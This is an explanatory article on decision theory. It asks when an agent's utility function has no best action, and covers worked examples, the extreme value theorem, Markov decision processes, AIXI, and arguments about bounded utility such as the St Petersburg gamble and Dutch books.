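# Utility functions with no best action: how to give an AI a well-defined optimum, and whether doing so makes it behave badly

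## What does it mean for an agent to have no best action?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among the things it can do. Much of decision theory, and much of the AI theory that borrows from it, describes an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. LessWrong's *utility functions*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, requires that the agent always prefer the outcome with the higher number. The numbers represent the agent's order of preference and, when chance is involved, how much risk the agent would run to get one outcome rather than another. They need not measure pleasure or money.

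An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so the theory uses expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with an even chance of utility 10 and utility 2 has an expected utility of 6. An agent that follows the theory would choose it over a certain utility of 5, but not over a certain utility of 7. A forum post, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, proposes that a rational agent should maximise the expected value of a utility function even when its options might lead to infinitely many outcomes. ("VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its axioms.) *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, a paper by Bales about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of task), uses the same theory as background.

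An agent's action set is all the actions, or whole plans of action, open to it. To maximise is to pick an action from that set whose expected utility no other action exceeds. The expected utility of that action is the maximum, the highest that any available action reaches. If two actions tie for the maximum, the agent can pick either. But if for every action there is another with higher expected utility, the set has no maximum and the agent cannot maximise.

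Suppose an agent's actions have utilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on without end. These utilities get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. The number 1 is their supremum, the lowest number that none of them exceeds. When a maximum exists, it equals the supremum, but here there is no maximum. The agent has no best action, because whatever it does, another available action has a higher expected utility. More information or more time to think would not help, since this is true even if the agent knows every option and its exact value.

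### The LessWrong question

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir posed this problem in a LessWrong post titled "Utility functions without a maximum". The post is dated 11 August 2020 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. Sudhir suspected that the question was elementary and perhaps 300 years old, but did not know what to search for.

In his example, the agent chooses a number t from the interval (0, 1], which includes 1 but not 0. The utility function is U(t) = t for every t below 1, and U(1) = 0.

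For any t below 1, the number halfway between t and 1, (t + 1)/2, is also below 1 and is larger than t, so it has higher utility. An agent considering 0.9 would do better with 0.95, and better still with 0.975. The one remaining action, t = 1, has utility 0, which is worse than every other action. So no action is best, although the supremum of the utilities is 1.

Sudhir's example has no best action because utility drops at t = 1. If U(1) were 1, t = 1 would be the best action. Removing t = 1 from the available actions would not help, because the utilities of the remaining actions would still approach a limit that none of them reaches. Whether the action at the limit is available but worthless, as in Sudhir's example, or unavailable, the agent can only get closer to that limit.

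The example condenses a more natural one, in which an agent holds a resource and gets utility f(t) from spending it at time t, where f grows with time. If the agent never spends the resource, it gets nothing. Whatever time the agent chooses, a later one would be better, so there is no best time to spend it. A reader replied that an infinite t would give infinite utility, leaving nothing further to decide. Sudhir answered that infinite t need not give infinite utility, and rewrote the problem on the interval from 0 to 1, with 1 in place of infinity. He also remarked that an adversary could always put an agent in this position. Other readers doubted that any real machine could face the problem.

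Sudhir anticipated the reply that the agent will obviously do something, and that what it does reveals its true utility function, so a utility function with no maximum cannot exist. This is partly right, because if an agent spends its resource at t = 0.97, one can always write down a function that peaks at 0.97 and say that the agent was maximising it. Sudhir makes a similar argument in another discussion, where he says that one can construct a utility function for a robot that shoots at blue things, and describes the robot as a "shooting-blue maximizer". But a designer has to write down a utility function before the agent acts, so one inferred from its behaviour is no use to them. Nor does such a function show that 0.97 was a sensible choice by the designer's standard, since an agent that spent the resource at t = 0.01 would also be a perfect maximiser of some function.

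Sudhir was worried about the designer's position, and he ends his question with it. A designer could try to hard-code the utility function to be "compact", by which Sudhir means roughly that the problem does not arise. He thought this would be hard to do without making the agent stupid.

### Naming a number

The problem seems to involve infinity, so it is natural to suspect that unlimited utility causes it. Stuart Armstrong examined this possibility in "Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options", which GreaterWrong dates to 1 February 2013. Two of his puzzles together settle whether unlimited utility is the cause.

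In one example, an immortal agent meets Omega, an all-powerful being who appears in many philosophical thought experiments. The agent may name any natural number, and Omega will give it that much utility. Omega will also compensate the agent for any utility it loses while deciding, such as through the time it takes to pronounce a very long number. Whatever number n the agent names, n + 1 would have been better. The available utilities have no upper bound, so there is not even a finite supremum. Any number the agent names, whether a million or a number too long to print, therefore falls short of what is possible by an unlimited amount.

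The other puzzle keeps the set-up and changes the payment. The agent names any real number r greater than 0 and receives 1 − r. Whatever r it names, half of r would have been better. Naming 0 would be best, but the rules exclude it. If the agent considers only sensible answers (r no larger than 1, say), its utility is bounded between 0 and 1, and there is still no best choice. Armstrong concluded that these problems come from unbounded options and not from unbounded utility: the agent has infinitely many options, and their utilities have no maximum.

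Both puzzles depend on the promise to compensate the agent for the effort of deciding. Suppose there is no such promise, and the agent reaches small values of r by halving, starting from 1, with each halving taking effort worth 0.01 utility. After k halvings, its net utility is 1 − 1/2ᵏ − 0.01k. The sixth halving adds about 0.016 to the payoff, which outweighs the effort, but the seventh adds only about 0.008. The agent's best action is therefore to stop at six, with a net utility of about 0.924. Arguably, promising open-ended compensation reintroduces unlimited utility, since Omega may have to compensate for any amount of effort. It is cleaner to suppose that naming a number takes no effort, which leaves the 1 − r puzzle unchanged.

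Lloyd Shapley had come close to this four decades earlier in *Lotteries and Menus* (1976), a comment on the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a lottery whose expected prize is infinite. Many people had read the paradox as an argument against unbounded utilities. Shapley replied that the logical challenge to them doesn't require a lottery. It also arises when an agent picks from a "menu" of outcomes that it can only rank from worse to better, which he illustrated with a game called "Blank Check". The comment was published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* the following year. Shapley was writing about unbounded utility, and the 1 − r puzzle shows that the problem isn't limited to that case. But his point about ranking still applies, because an agent has no best action whenever every option has a better one above it, however small the difference between them.

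The distances between utilities do affect how much an agent loses by settling for a suboptimal action. In the 1 − r puzzle, an agent that names 0.001 gives up less than 0.001 of utility relative to any other answer. In the natural-number puzzle, whatever number the agent names, other answers are better by arbitrarily large amounts.

### The waiting game

A small example, the waiting game, will make it easier to compare the proposals for dealing with these problems. An agent may stop on any day from day 1 onward. Stopping on day n gives it a utility of 1 − 1/n, and never stopping gives it 0.

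| Plan | Utility | Gain from waiting one more day |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on day 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stop on day 2 | 0.5 | about 0.167 |
| Stop on day 10 | 0.9 | about 0.009 |
| Stop on day 100 | 0.99 | about 0.0001 |
| Stop on day 1,000 | 0.999 | about 0.000001 |
| Never stop | 0 | none |

This example puts numbers on Sudhir's story of the resource, which is worth 1 − 1/n if the agent spends it on day n and nothing if the agent never spends it. It also matches his example on the interval. Spending the resource on days 2, 3 and 4 corresponds to t = 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and never spending it corresponds to t = 1, the action at the limit, which is worth nothing. The supremum is 1, but there is no maximum, because spending the resource on day n + 1 is always worth more than spending it on day n.

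The actions here are whole plans, such as "stop on day 10", not daily choices. An agent that compares stopping today with stopping tomorrow will find every day that stopping tomorrow gives more utility, so it will keep waiting and end up with 0. Each comparison is correct, but together they lead the agent to follow the plan "never stop", and no plan gives less utility than that.

Choosing the stopping day at random does not produce a best plan either. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between day 10 and day 100 has an expected utility of 0.945, while stopping on day 19 gives slightly more, about 0.947. For any lottery over stopping days, each possible utility is below 1, so the expected utility is also below 1, and some fixed day gives more.

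The waiting game has a precedent in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006), which describes an agent that receives no reward until it first takes a certain action. If it first takes that action in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which equals the waiting game's 1 − 1/k. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, its best plan is to act in the last cycle, which earns 0.9 with ten cycles and 0.999 with a thousand. As the lifetime grows, the best plan earns more, but it also gets closer to the plan of never acting, which earns nothing. Hutter writes that "Immortal agents are lazy", because with an endless lifetime his reward-maximising agent never acts and gets zero reward, although it could have got arbitrarily close to 1.

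### What a designer would want

"Compact utility function" is an informal phrase. Mathematicians apply "compact" to sets, and a set is compact when every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. On the number line, that means a set that is closed (it contains its own end points) and bounded. Sudhir's interval is not compact because it lacks the end point 0. Adding 0 would make it compact, but the agent would still have no best action because t = 1 would still yield nothing. A designer wants a best action to exist. The standard theorem that guarantees one requires a compact action set and a condition on the utility function that rules out drops like the one at t = 1.

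When the original goal leaves an agent with no best action, the designer can repair it by changing the utility function or the action set so that a best action exists. The remaining questions are how to make this repair and how much worse, if at all, it makes the agent behave, judged by the original goal.

In the waiting game the two can differ greatly. If the designer changes the utility of never stopping from 0 to 1, the agent has a best action, which is to wait forever, but its utility under the original function is 0. If the designer instead removes every plan that involves waiting beyond day 10, including the plan of never stopping, the best action is to stop on day 10, with a utility of 0.9. This is less than 0.1 below the utility of any plan originally available.

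## Which conditions guarantee a best action?

The standard guarantee comes from the extreme value theorem, which Bernard Bolzano proved in the 1830s for continuous functions on a closed interval. A slightly more general version applies to an agent's choices. If the set of available actions is compact and non-empty, and the utility function is upper semicontinuous, then at least one available action maximizes utility.

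A utility function is upper semicontinuous if it never drops suddenly at a limit. More exactly, whenever a sequence of actions converges to an action a and their utilities approach some level, U(a) must be at least that level. The function also fails this condition if the utilities grow without limit as the actions approach a. Upward jumps are allowed. If U(t) = t for every t below 1 and U(1) = 3, then t = 1 is the best action. Ordinary continuity rules out jumps in both directions, so it is a stronger condition than necessary.

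The proof takes four steps.

1. Let s be the supremum of the available utilities, or infinity if they have no upper bound. Some actions have utilities as close to s as one likes (or as large as one likes), so pick a sequence of actions whose utilities approach s.
2. Because the action set is compact, part of this sequence converges to an action a that belongs to the set.
3. The utilities along that part still approach s. Because the utility function is upper semicontinuous, U(a) is at least s.
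4. U(a) is an ordinary number, so s cannot be infinite. No action exceeds the supremum, so U(a) is also at most s. Therefore U(a) = s, and a is a best action.

The proof shows that utility has an upper bound, so the theorem does not need to assume one. The proof does not give a way to find a, which may be very hard even when a exists.

### Dropping one condition at a time

The 1 − r puzzle, with r greater than 0 and at most 1, meets every condition except compactness. Its utility is continuous and bounded, but the answers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on converge to 0, which the rules exclude. Every subsequence of them also converges to 0, so the proof fails at step 2 because 0 is not an available action. If the rules allowed 0, the action set would be compact.

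Adding the missing end point 0, with utility 0, to Sudhir's LessWrong example makes the action set the compact set [0, 1], but the agent still has no best action. The example is therefore a different problem, though it looks like the same one and Sudhir called its utility function "noncompact".

So noncompactness is the wrong diagnosis for this example. In the enlarged version, step 2 of the proof works because the actions 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to t = 1, which the agent can choose. Step 3 fails because their utilities approach 1 while U(1) is 0. Adding actions to make the set compact therefore does not produce a best action here. The designer has to raise U(1) to at least 1. If U(1) were 0.95, the agent would still do better with t = 0.96, and better again with t = 0.97.

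The requirement that the action set be non-empty sounds like a formality, but a designer who forbids enough actions can violate it.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an agent chooses t strictly between 0 and 1, with utility t(1 − t). The action set excludes both endpoints, so it isn't compact, yet t = 0.5 is the best action, with utility 0.25.

### A precise meaning for "compact utility function"

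In that last example, the missing end points do not matter because utility is low near them. More generally, the whole set of actions need not be compact. A best action exists if the utility function is upper semicontinuous and, for at least one number c, the set of actions with utility at least c is non-empty and compact. The extreme value theorem then gives a best action within that set. Every action outside it has utility below c, so none is better.

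For the function t(1 − t) and c = 0.16, the actions with utility of at least c are those from 0.2 to 0.8, including the end points, and they form a compact set. The condition can also hold when the action set has no upper limit. For example, if a shop can order any quantity q of a good for a profit of 10q − q², only orders from 0 to 10 avoid a loss. The best of these is 5, for a profit of 25.

Neither puzzle meets the condition, and both halves of it are needed. In the 1 − r puzzle, the answers worth at least c run from 0 to 1 − c but leave out 0, however close to 1 the designer sets c. In the LessWrong example, the actions worth at least 0.9 run from 0.9 to 1 but leave out 1, so neither set is compact. Setting c = 0 in the enlarged version gives a compact set, the whole of [0, 1], but the function drops at t = 1, so it is not upper semicontinuous.

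This condition is arguably the best precise reading of Sudhir's wish for a "compact" utility function, or of the phrase "a utility function compact over the action space". If "compact" described only the action set, the enlarged LessWrong example would qualify despite having no best action, and so would the 1 − r puzzle if "compact" meant "bounded". Requiring the set of utilities that actions reach to be compact would guarantee a maximum, but almost by definition, since the designer would already have to know that some action reaches the top value. A designer can often check the condition on actions worth at least c without finding the best action. That condition also excludes little, since it holds for every upper semicontinuous function with exactly one best action: setting c to the maximum leaves a set with a single member.

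Operations researchers already use a similar condition. Feinberg and Lewis (2015), in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes*, call a function "inf-compact" if, for every number λ, the points where its value is at most λ form a compact set. The definition uses "at most" because they minimise costs; reversing the sign turns costs into utilities and "at most" into "at least". Inf-compactness is stronger than a single decision needs, because it requires compactness at every level rather than just one. It also implies lower semicontinuity, the mirror image of upper semicontinuity, so no separate condition is needed to rule out sudden jumps.

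### Plans that never end

An agent that acts forever chooses among plans, and the set of all its possible plans is compact if it has only finitely many actions at each step, even though each plan contains infinitely many choices.

To see this, we count two plans as close if they agree for a long time. A sequence of plans converges to a given plan if, for each day, all the plans from some point in the sequence onward have the given plan's action on that day. In any infinite sequence of plans, infinitely many must share an action on day 1, because only finitely many actions are possible that day. We keep only those plans. Infinitely many of them must share an action on day 2, so we keep only those, and continue in the same way for every later day. The shared actions make up a plan. If we pick one of the remaining plans after each round, always further along the original sequence, we get a subsequence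 that converges to this plan.

Tychonoff's theorem states that any product of compact sets is compact, so the result also holds with infinitely many actions at each step, if those actions form a compact set. The argument also covers a policy, which is a plan that responds to what the agent observes by giving an action for every possible history. If there are finitely many possible observations, we can list the finite histories and go through them one at a time, as with the days.

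The theorem's other condition concerns utility. Suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 each day, and its utility is the sum of these rewards, with each day's reward weighted 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. This weighting is called discounting, and it is assumed here, not recommended. Two plans that agree for N days can differ in utility by at most 10 × 0.9ᴺ, the total weight of the later days. After 100 days of agreement, that is less than 0.0003. Discounted reward is therefore continuous on the set of plans, and a best plan exists.

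Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this result in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that under every policy the expected discounted reward still to come shrinks to zero as time passes. The last condition holds in every environment if the discount weights have a finite sum.

For agents that do not discount, the condition as worded appears too weak. In the waiting game, each plan eventually has no reward left to come, whether the agent has stopped or never will. The condition therefore holds for each plan, but there is no best plan. A best plan would be guaranteed if the remaining reward shrank at a common rate for all plans. The waiting game has no such rate, because on any day, however late, some plan still has almost all of its reward ahead of it. It is also not enough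 for every plan to have a finite total reward, since that is true of the waiting game too. Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* calls problems with this property "convergent".

### Why the waiting game has no best plan

The agent in the waiting game has two actions each day, wait or stop, so its plans form a compact set. The plans "stop on day 1", "stop on day 2" and so on converge to "never stop", since each matches it for one day longer than the last. Their utilities approach 1, but "never stop" has utility 0.

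The proof therefore fails at step 3, as it does for Sudhir's example, whereas for the 1 − r puzzle it fails at step 2.

A 1967 theorem by Siegmund in optimal stopping, the study of when to halt a random process, addresses this drop. As *Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (1983) presents it, an optimal stopping rule exists if the expected value of the largest payoff is finite and the payoff for never stopping equals the limit superior of the other payoffs, the highest level that they keep coming arbitrarily close to. (A rule here may include never stopping.) The waiting game meets the first condition, since no payoff exceeds 1, but fails the second because its payoffs have a limit superior of 1 and the payoff for never stopping is 0.

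### Why randomising does not help

In the waiting game, every lottery over stopping days is worse than some fixed day. The same is true of lotteries over actions in any decision that has a finite supremum but no best action.

If no action reaches the supremum, s, then every action falls short of it by some positive amount. The expected shortfall of a lottery over actions is an average of these amounts, so it is also positive, and the lottery's expected utility is below s. By the definition of a supremum, some single action has a higher utility than the lottery's expected utility, so the agent would do better to choose that action.

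The same is true if the lottery covers infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent in the waiting game stops on day 1 with probability 1/2, on day 2 with probability 1/4, on day 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is about 0.307, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by stopping on day 2.

The argument works only if the supremum is finite. A commenter on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* pointed out that when utilities are unlimited, a lottery over numbers can have an infinite expected value, which raises other problems.

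### Infinite action sets in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step the process is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action determine the agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Most known results on best policies concern processes with discounting.

*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) shows that a discounted process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy. At least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. David Blackwell proved in 1970 that if a process has an optimal policy, it has a stationary one, according to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica's bibliography of his work.

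With infinitely many actions, discounting alone does not guarantee a best action. Suppose the agent plays the 1 − r puzzle at every step. Whatever policy it follows, it would do better to halve every answer. Discounting makes distant rewards count for less, but here there is no best action even at the first step.

Near-optimal policies exist under weaker conditions than optimal ones. Light considers processes with countably many states, compact action sets and bounded rewards, without requiring rewards or transitions to be continuous. For any ε > 0, such a process has a stationary policy whose value is within ε of the supremum from every starting state. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, obtained near-optimal stationary policies for countable states and actions when rewards are unbounded. His most important condition bounds the difference between the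 reward at one step and the expected reward at the next.

To get an exactly optimal policy, one has to control what happens at limits, as in the extreme value theorem. Light gives a set of conditions that goes back to work by Maitra in 1968:

- The actions available in each state form a compact set, and an action that stays available as the state approaches a limit is still available at the limit.
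- Rewards are bounded and upper semicontinuous.
- The probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the current state and the action.

The condition on probabilities is there because an action affects later rewards through the state it leads to. It has no counterpart in a single choice with known utilities. Suppose a machine can run each day at any fraction t of its rated speed, from 0 to 1 inclusive. It produces output worth t, but breaks for good if it runs at exactly t = 1. The action set is compact and the daily reward is continuous. With a discount factor of 0.9, running at a constant speed below 1 is worth 10t in total, which can be as close to 10 as the agent likes but never reaches it. Running at full speed on day 1 is worth only 1, because the machine never works again. No policy is best, because the next state changes abruptly at t = 1.

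The extreme value theorem also applies to whole policies in these processes. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites a 1975 result by Schäl: if the action set is compact and the same in every state, and a continuity assumption holds, then the probability distributions over histories that policies can produce form a compact set. Under the 2018 paper's own assumptions, expected discounted reward is upper semicontinuous on that set, so some policy reaches the maximum.

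Infinite state spaces raise a different problem. To calculate a policy's expected value, the functions involved must be measurable, meaning regular enough to average. Blackwell's 1965 paper on discounted processes contains an example, which Light repeats, where states and actions are both numbers from 0 to 1 and every reward is either 0 or 1. The agent has a best immediate action in each state, but the function that gives the best available reward in each state is not measurable in the usual (Borel) sense, even though the reward function is. Theorists deal with this by allowing a wider class of measurable functions, which restores near-optimal policies.

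Requiring a compact action set excludes some practical problems. For example, a firm managing its stock can order any amount, with no natural upper limit. Feinberg and Lewis describe how theorists replaced compact action sets with conditions on costs, such as inf-compactness, and they apply a version of these conditions to inventory control. There, the best policy is often to wait until stock falls below a level s and then order enough to bring it up to a level S. Feinberg and Lewis also give every forbidden action an infinite cost, so they don't need a separate list of permitted actions. A designer can do the same to replace a restriction on the action set with a change to the utility function.

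Rewards must also be bounded, because rewards that grow fast enough can cancel the discount. Suppose stopping on day n gives a reward of (1 − 1/n)/0.9ⁿ⁻¹, and the agent discounts by 0.9 a day. The reward on day 50 is about 171, but its discounted value is 0.98. The discounted value on day n is 1 − 1/n, which keeps rising, so no stopping day is best, as in the waiting game. Removing the discount also causes problems, even when rewards are never negative. Blackwell studied that case in a separate paper. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), a critique of that paper, describes his example of a process with no near-optimal plan of the kind he was looking for. His results for discounted processes therefore do not hold in general when there is no discount.

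### Why AIXI has finitely many actions

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general agent. It does not know which environment it is in, so it maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of all environments that a broad class of programs can describe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) ensures that AIXI has an optimal policy by assuming that the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions and percepts (what the agent receives from the environment at each step). Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists for every environment in the mixture.

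Assuming finitely many actions is convenient for a model like AIXI, which is meant to cover almost any environment. With finitely many actions per step, the set of policies is compact and no action is the limit of other actions, so the environment can respond to each action in any way at all. With infinitely many actions, a theorist would have to require that each environment respond to them without sudden drops, as in Maitra's conditions, and this would heavily restrict the model. If AIXI could choose any natural number at each step, a very short program could give it a reward of 1 − 1/n for choosing n, and no policy would be best in that environment.

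But having finitely many actions is not enough to guarantee a best one, since the waiting game has only two per day. AIXI's guarantee also depends on its bounded, discounted rewards, which make utility continuous on the set of histories. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace these rewards with a utility function over entire histories and prove that an optimal policy exists if that function is continuous. They consider only agents that care about events at finite times. They note that optimal policies are "commonly undefined" for "tail events", which depend on how a history continues for ever and not on any finite part of it.

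Continuity excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Histories in which it presses the button later and later converge to one in which it never presses it, and utility drops from 1 to 0 at that limit. The agent still has a best plan, which is to press the button now. But if later presses are worth more, as later stopping days are in the waiting game, it has no best plan. The opposite goal, never pressing the button, is not continuous either, but it is upper semicontinuous, because utility can only jump upwards at a limit. The extreme value theorem can therefore apply to a prohibition of this kind, but not to an instruction to do something eventually, with no deadline.

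## Is a bounded utility function enough?

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers. A bounded function may have no highest value. In the waiting game, for example, utility is bounded but no plan has the highest utility. A function can be bounded, have a highest value, both or neither. The two properties are easy to confuse, and *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post that defends bounded utility, treats "my utility function has a maximum and minimum value" as another way to say that the function is bounded.

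| | Some action reaches the maximum | No action reaches a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded utility** | The waiting game with only days 1 to 10 allowed: day 10 gives 0.9 | The full waiting game: day n + 1 always beats day n |
| **Unbounded utility** | One unit of utility per coin, and a choice of 5, 10 or 20 coins: 20 is best | Armstrong's natural-number puzzle: naming n + 1 always beats naming n |

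In the coin example, utility is unbounded because there is no largest possible number of coins, even though this agent can get at most 20. If one of the available actions has the highest utility, that utility is an upper limit for all of them. Utility can then be unbounded above only over outcomes that no available action guarantees.

### What a bound secures

When an action has infinitely many possible outcomes, its expected utility is an infinite sum, which may have no finite value if utilities are unbounded. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, every expected utility does too, whatever the probabilities.

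The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility. The probability of winning 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. Yet the player is sure to receive a finite prize, and has a 15/16 chance of receiving 16 or less.

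Now suppose the prizes are in dollars and the player's utility for x dollars is 1 − 1/x, which never exceeds 1. The gamble's expected utility is then 2/3, the same as the utility of a certain $3. A simple cap also keeps the expected utility finite. If utility equals the number of dollars up to 2²⁰ (about a million) and stays level after that, the gamble is worth $21.

Without bounds, an expected utility can also be undefined rather than infinite. In a variant called the Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected utility. Their sum approaches about 0.693 if they are added in that order, but about 0.347 if two losses follow each gain. Nothing in the game favours one order over the other. With bounded utility, the order of addition never matters.

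In Armstrong's natural-number puzzle, an agent names a natural number and Omega gives it that much utility. Wei Dai replied with a strategy that has infinite expected utility. The agent writes down a 1 and starts tossing a coin. It adds a zero after each head, and at the first tail it stops and hands the number to Omega. It has a 1/2 chance of naming 1, a 1/4 chance of naming 10 and a 1/8 chance of naming 100. These outcomes contribute 0.5, 2.5 and 12.5 to the expected utility. Each later contribution is five times the one before, so their sum is infinite, although the procedure ends with probability 1.

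Wei Dai added that an agent that does nothing also has infinite expected utility if it assigns any positive probability to an Omega that will someday award such a random prize unasked. Armstrong answered that the agent could still improve the procedure by adding 1 to the final number. If all infinite expectations count as equal, doing nothing is as good as anything else. If the improved procedure counts as better, there is again no best action, because the agent could always add a larger number.

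### Deriving a bound from axioms

Some theorists conclude that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. One argument starts from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons are transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers (independence). No lottery is infinitely better than another (continuity).

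The theorem that derives expected utility from these axioms covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains, an agent can satisfy every axiom and still value an infinite lottery in a way that has nothing to do with its outcomes. It could be indifferent between all the outcomes and yet prefer some infinite lottery over them to any one of them. The post therefore adds a premise, which gives this argument:

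1. The agent satisfies the axioms for all lotteries, so every lottery has a utility that is a real number.
2. That number is the lottery's expected utility, even when there are infinitely many outcomes.
3. If utility had no upper limit, there would be outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a St Petersburg lottery over them would have no real number as its expected utility.
4. So utility has an upper limit and, by the same reasoning about bad outcomes, a lower one.

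Premise 2 is the added one. A participant in the forum discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected to a similar addition, arguing that such an axiom is only an indirect way to assume boundedness unless it is appealing in itself. This is a fair criticism of premise 2, which seems compelling mainly because expected utility works so well in finite cases.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory is harder to dismiss in this way. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about preference. Under his seventh axiom, P7, if an agent finds one option at least as good as every possible outcome of a second option, it must also find the first option at least as good as the second option itself. P7 is plausible for reasons unrelated to bounded utility, but it rules out unbounded utility in a few steps.

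Let A and B be St Petersburg tickets that depend on different coins. A is better than any particular prize B could pay, because even a version of A that pays nothing after toss n is worth n. By P7, A is at least as good as B. Now let A⁺ be the same as A, except that a head on the first toss pays 3 instead of 2. Each prize of A⁺ is still finite, so B is better than each of them and, by P7, at least as good as A⁺. But A⁺ is better than A, and A is at least as good as B, so B would have to be better than itself.

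An agent can avoid the contradiction by rejecting P7, but Savage's remaining axioms do not guarantee that expected utility describes the agent's preferences over gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

### Sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against any agent that has unbounded utility and treats infinitely many states of the world as possible. A simplified version uses a coin tossed until it lands heads. A bet is void if the first head falls on a toss not listed for it.

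| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first head is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if the first head is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if the first head is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The bets continue in this pattern without end. The possible loss on each is one more than the possible win on the bet before, and the possible win is one more than twice the possible loss. Every bet has positive expected utility, but an agent that accepts them all loses exactly 1 in total, wherever the first head falls. For example, if it falls on toss 3, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes more than double each time, so if utility were bounded, the bookmaker would eventually have nothing valuable enough to offer.

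In a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, McGee conceded that no one can make infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices.

Agents with bounded utility also fail when they have infinitely many choices, which weakens this defence. McGee's bets have the same structure as the waiting game. Accepting only the first bet is worth 1/4, the first two 3/8, and the first three 7/16. These values approach 1/2, but accepting every bet gives −1. Always waiting is likewise the worst plan in the waiting game, even though utility there is bounded. McGee's Dutch book is therefore weak evidence against unbounded utility in particular.

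Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe a sure loss that takes only two choices. Lin values every extra dollar equally, without limit, and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers her $100 plus a similar ticket, B, based on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip to make the swap costs $50. Lin goes, because the tickets are equally good and she would come out $50 ahead. Before swapping, she learns that B has paid $16. A is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

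Lin would have refused the swap whatever B had paid. She could have foreseen this before she left, and staying at home was certain to turn out better. Unlike an agent facing McGee's bets, she had a simple alternative that no other option beat. Russell and Isaacs stress this difference because choosing a strategy that another one beats is no great fault if the same is true of every strategy.

Lin's trouble arises because a St Petersburg ticket is worth more than every prize it can pay, so learning the result always disappoints its owner. An average normally lies between the values it averages. *Trust in Bayes*, a forum post that takes this point from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, gives the example of a coin that determines whether someone rolls a four-sided or a ten-sided die. The overall chance of rolling a 1 must lie between 0.1 and 0.25.

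### Arguments that do not assume a utility function

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's loss to her violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle concerns possibilities divided into a finite or countably infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better in at least one case, it must be better overall. Lin prefers ticket A to ticket B given any result for B, and B to A given any result for A. To satisfy the principle, she would therefore have to prefer each ticket to the other.

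Savage's sure-thing principle covers only finite lists of cases. A common argument for it is that people who violate it will sometimes pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that this is an equally good reason to extend the principle to infinite lists, since even an ordinary question, such as what is outside the window, can have infinitely many answers. A theorist can reject the argument for both finite and infinite lists, but it is hard to accept it for only one.

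The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar result with even fewer assumptions. He did not assume that the agent has a utility function, or that it can compare all lotteries, or that its preferences are transitive. He showed that these three conditions conflict:

- The agent never prefers each of two lotteries to the other.
- There is a baseline outcome X₀, a better outcome X₁, and an endless series of further outcomes X₂, X₃ and so on, where the agent prefers an even chance of the next outcome or the baseline to the current outcome for certain.
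- If the agent prefers each lottery in one series to the corresponding lottery in another, it also prefers a mixture of the first series to a mixture of the second with the same probabilities.

Let L be the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose we replace X₀ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. The agent prefers every replacement, so by the third condition it prefers the new lottery. But the new lottery gives X₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on, and X₀ with the remaining 1/2. This is the same lottery as L, so the agent prefers L to L.

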